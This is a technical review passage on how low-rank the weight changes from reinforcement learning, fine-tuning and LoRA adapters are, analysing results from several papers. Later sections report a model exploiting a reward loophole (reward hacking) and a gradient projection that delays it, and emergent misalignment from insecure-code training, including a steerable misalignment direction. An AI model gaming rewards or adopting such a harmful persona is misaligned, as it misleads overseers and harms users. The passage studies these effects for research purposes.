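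Weight changes provide stronger evidence for low rank, though not for rank one. In *InRank*, Zhao and colleagues froze GPT-2's initial weights and trained only a factored change to them, adding rank whenever the existing directions seemed too few. The model predicted text about as well as one trained normally, and the change never used more than 33 percent of the available rank, which would be about 250 directions in a 768-by-768 matrix. A change of this rank is therefore enough, but ordinary training may still produce changes of higher rank.

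Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Perplexity* that limiting rank can change what a model learns even when its prediction error barely changes. They pretrained LLaMA-type models with 60 to 350 million parameters, using five low-rank methods and ordinary training. Wherever they could average the weights of models trained by different methods, the loss was higher partway between two models than at either model, and this barrier grew during training. The low-rank models' internal activations also diverged from those of ordinarily trained models, mostly in later layers. GaLore, whose low-rank updates can add up to a full-rank change, stayed closest to ordinary training, which suggests that the total weight change in ordinary pretraining needs many directions.

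### The leading direction after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a pretrained model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect ones less likely.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined what this training does to each weight matrix. They decomposed the change ΔW into singular directions, kept only the leading term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and multiplied it by

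α = ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm. The result has rank one but the same norm as the full change. They added it to the original weights of each matrix and tested the model on reasoning problems.

In experiments on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the rank-one versions averaged 99.17 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy. They did slightly worse than the full models early in training and matched them later. The result also held for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself. The fully trained model won 65 percent of its games against another language model, and the rank-one version won 62 percent.

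Cai and colleagues say this recovers over 99 percent of the performance gain, but they measure the ratio of the two accuracies, which includes what the model could do before training. If a model solved 60 percent of problems before training and 80 percent afterward, a ratio of 99 percent would mean that the rank-one version solved 79.2 percent and recovered 96 percent of the gain.

Other kinds of training gave very different results. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written solutions. In distillation, it learns from a stronger model, either by reproducing that model's text or by matching its predictions on text the learner generates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives results on 500 math problems.

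| Training method | Average norm of ΔW | Leading direction's share of the norm | Accuracy ratio, leading direction only | Accuracy ratio, top 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 93.3% |
| Distillation, learner's texts | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 89.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.8% |
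| Distillation, stronger model's texts | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.3% |

Reinforcement learning has the most concentrated change, but concentration alone doesn't explain the accuracy ratios. The leading direction's share is only 2.5 times as large as in supervised fine-tuning, while the accuracy ratio is 40 times as large. The sizes of the changes differ much more, by a factor of about 1,000. Supervised fine-tuning's accuracy ratio of 2.5 percent must be far below what the original model could do, so the amplified direction broke the model as well as failing to reproduce the effects of fine-tuning. Putting a large change into a single direction may break a model whatever the training method.

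The middle rows are also hard to interpret. In one of the reinforcement learning runs, the model reached 73 percent of its final accuracy on the same problems after a tenth of the training. Ratios of 56 and 62 percent may therefore reflect damage to the original model instead of partial recovery.

### Why recovery does not imply rank one

Suppose, for example, that ΔW has one singular value of 2 and a hundred singular values of 1. Its norm is √104, or about 10.2, so the leading direction has 19.6 percent of the norm, close to the average that Cai and colleagues measured for reinforcement learning. The rank of ΔW is 101, and its effective rank is about the same. Rescaling replaces all 101 directions with the leading one at a strength of 10.2, about five times its strength in the trained model.

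The experiment therefore tests whether one amplified channel per matrix is enough to reproduce the accuracy, not whether ΔW has rank one. The measurements show that ΔW has higher rank. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that each ΔW had one large singular value, followed by a long, slowly declining tail that held most of the squared norm. They report that without rescaling, the leading direction is too weak to have much effect.

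Cai and colleagues also tested other singular directions one at a time, and several with large singular values improved reasoning substantially, though less than the leading direction did. Ye and colleagues trained rank-one adapters, which can add only one direction to each matrix, and found that their overall similarity to the leading directions from full training was close to zero. The output directions matched better than the input directions, which suggests that different inputs can trigger a similar adjustment to the output.

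Ye and colleagues partly explain the strong leading direction by noting that each token contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, though this is true of every kind of training. A more specific explanation may be that the model needs to make a similar adjustment on many different problems. Cai and colleagues found that the original model reached nearly the accuracy of full training when given only the first 20 tokens of the rank-one model's solution. The tokens that reinforcement learning changed included openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "Wait". An amplified channel could make these choices more likely and so draw on abilities the model already had.

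The other directions affect behavior outside mathematics. Ye and colleagues compared fully trained models with their rank-one versions on tests of general knowledge, safety and instruction following. The rank-one versions scored lower in most cases. For Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the safety score fell from 77.4 to 73.2 and the general-knowledge score from 74.3 to 71.2.

They conclude that the discarded directions preserve these abilities. But the related model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.3 and 74.6 on the same two tests. If training started from that model, it already had these abilities, and adding the amplified direction reduced them. The smaller directions may offset side effects of the leading one, or the leading one may cause harm only at five times its normal strength. In one Llama model also trained with supervised fine-tuning, keeping only the rank-one part raised the safety score from 45.2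 to 66.1.

Ye and colleagues also limited the rank during training. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated change with its leading direction. On an arithmetic puzzle, two models earned lower training rewards this way than with ordinary reinforcement learning but did almost as well on test problems. The discarded directions seem to have improved the fit to the training problems more than performance on new ones. The models' safety scores, however, dropped noticeably.

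### A straight path through weight space

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, also report rank-one updates, but they use the term for a different property. They saved three models at every step of reinforcement learning, flattened each matrix's change into a vector, and stacked the vectors from successive steps. A stack of rank one means that the matrix's weights moved along a single line, but the matrix that gives the line's direction can have any rank. For example, if training adds the same small multiple of the identity matrix at every step, the path has rank one but the accumulated change has full rank.

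The weights followed a nearly straight path during training. Keeping only the part of each matrix's change that lay along its main direction preserved nearly all of the gain on math problems, and for most matrices this part grew almost linearly with the number of steps. Wei and colleagues used this pattern to predict later weights from the first 15 to 20 percent of training. With the predicted weights, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 71.6 percent of problems, compared with 71.5 percent after full training and 48.2 percent before it.

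Cai and colleagues had developed a similar method that predicts a rank-one matrix instead of a flattened direction. It reached 67.3 percent with the same amount of training in the comparison by Wei and colleagues. The two methods also predict in different ways, so the rank limit may not explain the gap, but the better predictions did not require low-rank matrices.

### Updates outside the leading directions of the weights

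The studies of ΔW above don't show where the changes fall relative to the pretrained matrix W, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that reinforcement learning largely avoids the leading singular directions of W. One might expect fine-tuning to strengthen these directions instead, because growth in a network with factored weights is faster along channels that are already strong.

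Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left the singular values of W almost unchanged and rotated its leading directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. They also identified the entries that contribute most to a low-rank approximation of W, and found that reinforcement learning changed these entries less often than expected by chance. The same patterns appeared in models trained as agents for web research and software tasks, and in models trained on human preferences.

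In a second experiment, the researchers allowed only some entries to change. When they trained only the marked entries, which made up half of the total, the model learned more slowly than with any other subset they tested. When they trained the unmarked entries and those with small values, about 70 percent of the total, training closely followed the course of ordinary reinforcement learning. PiSSA, an adapter method that starts from the leading singular directions of W, gave no clear benefit over ordinary adapters and often became unstable at high learning rates.

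These results are compatible with those of Cai and colleagues, because ΔW can have one dominant direction that differs from the leading directions of W. For example, if W is diagonal with entries 10, 5 and 1, adding 0.1 to the last entry is a rank-one update that doesn't affect the two strongest channels. But these results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies the strongest channels from pretraining.

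The small size of the changes explains part of the finding. No singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, and reinforcement learning makes very small changes. *ISO* (2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 reinforcement learning updates. Relative to the size of the weights, its singular values had changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of a model after supervised fine-tuning. When the paper adjusted for the size of the whole change, the part that altered singular values after reinforcement learning was about as large as in a change with no preferred direction. That part was far larger after supervised fine-tuning. This measure therefore gives stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning acts along the existing singular directions than that reinforcement learning avoids them.

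Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the pretrained weights. To test this, they rotated or reordered the coordinates inside two attention layers without changing what the model computed. Training then changed a different set of entries in those layers, and the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level. The test is weaker than it looks because rotation changes what each entry represents, so the overlap could fall even if training changed the model's function in the same way.

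### How many directions the changes contain

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's parameters, but that the changes had nearly full rank in almost every matrix. A matrix with few nonzero entries can have full rank, as the identity matrix does.

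Rounding affects both results. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a small enough change to a weight is lost. Zhu and colleagues accounted for this and found that 36 to 92 percent of stored weights stayed the same under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent under supervised fine-tuning. At a higher learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change. Rounding can also raise the rank of an update. The matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has rank one, but if the 1 is lost to rounding, the rows become (4, 2) and (2, 0) and the rank is two.

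Measures that give less weight to tiny directions still disagree about how compact the changes are. *GeoRA* (2026) found that a few leading directions held much of the full reinforcement learning change, and argued that this makes low-rank adapters suitable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on code, examined the weight differences between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The top ten singular values of each difference matrix accounted for only 10 to 19 percent of its squared norm. Attention matrices were more concentrated than feed-forward matrices, but the top fifth of directions held less than 80 percent of the squared norm in both types. However, subtracting one trained model's weights from another's can cancel a direction that both changes share, so the difference may look less concentrated than either model's change from its starting point.

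### Reward hacking and the dominant direction

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured its true reward on problems without one. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited the loophole within about 50 steps, when its training reward approached 0.9.

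The researchers measured the similarity between the leading output directions of ΔW at steps 20 and 80, where 1 means the direction stayed the same. In a clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In the hacking run, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. The model found the loophole between these two steps, so the rotation may be a result of learning a new strategy rather than its cause.

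To keep the model on the intended task, Deng and colleagues first trained it for a small number of steps on clean, supervised examples. They took the leading output directions of the resulting weight change as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with

UΛUᵀG,

where the diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to the stronger directions. With one direction u, this becomes uuᵀG. Every gradient can then write only along u, although it can still choose which input direction to read. Under plain gradient steps, the accumulated change to each matrix would have rank one.

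The table gives the true reward for this method and three others. Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization looks for solutions where small weight changes barely affect the loss.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
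| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

In the earlier shortcut examples, the dominant direction often carried the shortcut. In this experiment, the dominant direction from clean training serves the intended task, and restricting training to it blocks the shortcut. A bias toward one direction can therefore protect the intended behavior if that direction comes from data without the loophole.

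The projection delays hacking but may not prevent it. With one direction, the model did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps. With five or ten, it went about 200 steps before reaching it. The batch settings imply that two epochs take roughly 190 steps, so the last column ends at about the point where the runs with five or ten directions may begin to exploit the loophole.

Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. It covers one small model and one kind of loophole, and it has no control that projects the gradient onto random directions. That control would also discard most of the gradient, so it would show how much of the benefit comes from the clean directions and how much from limiting what the model can learn.

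### Rank-one adapters and broad misalignment

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained matrix W fixed and adds a trainable product BA to it. The rank of BA is at most the number of columns of B, so researchers can set the maximum rank of the change before training. They have used LoRA to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

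In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to code and counted the answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
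| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The rank-one adapter produced the most general misalignment, while insecure code was most common at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time across four runs. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity for a solution specific to insecure code, so training strengthens a general direction for harmful behavior that the model already has. With more capacity, training can confine the new behavior to code.

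Several results support the idea that such a direction exists. Drake and Eberstadt computed the average difference in internal activations between misaligned and aligned answers. When they added this difference to another model that shared only its pretraining with the first, 2.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. They also report that Soligo and colleagues earlier extracted a similar direction from a model with a rank-one adapter and used it to steer the original model and to intervene on two other fine-tuned versions.

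The evidence that adapters write along this direction is less consistent. In the rank-32 adapters, the weight change along it was 3.7 times as strong as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times under full fine-tuning. But this difference disappeared when the researchers used a misalignment direction constructed from independent data.

Rank may not be the only cause of the trend in the table either. Each rank had a single run. The rank-64 adapters also learned the examples better than the rank-one adapters, reaching a lower training loss. At a lower learning rate, the rank-one adapter learned nothing and showed no extra misalignment. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank.

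Because the researchers imposed the rank, these experiments show that one direction per matrix is enough to produce broad misalignment, but not that gradient descent would choose such a solution by itself. Gradient descent did not choose one in training on insecure code without a rank limit. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice produced broad misalignment in about 22 percent of answers, so the effect doesn't require a rank limit.

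Fine-tuning on different harmful datasets may produce similar weight changes. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found relatively high cosine similarity between the weight changes from different narrow tasks. Interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned models also produced coherent, broadly misaligned models. However, similar weight changes need not be low-rank, since two full-rank matrices can be identical.
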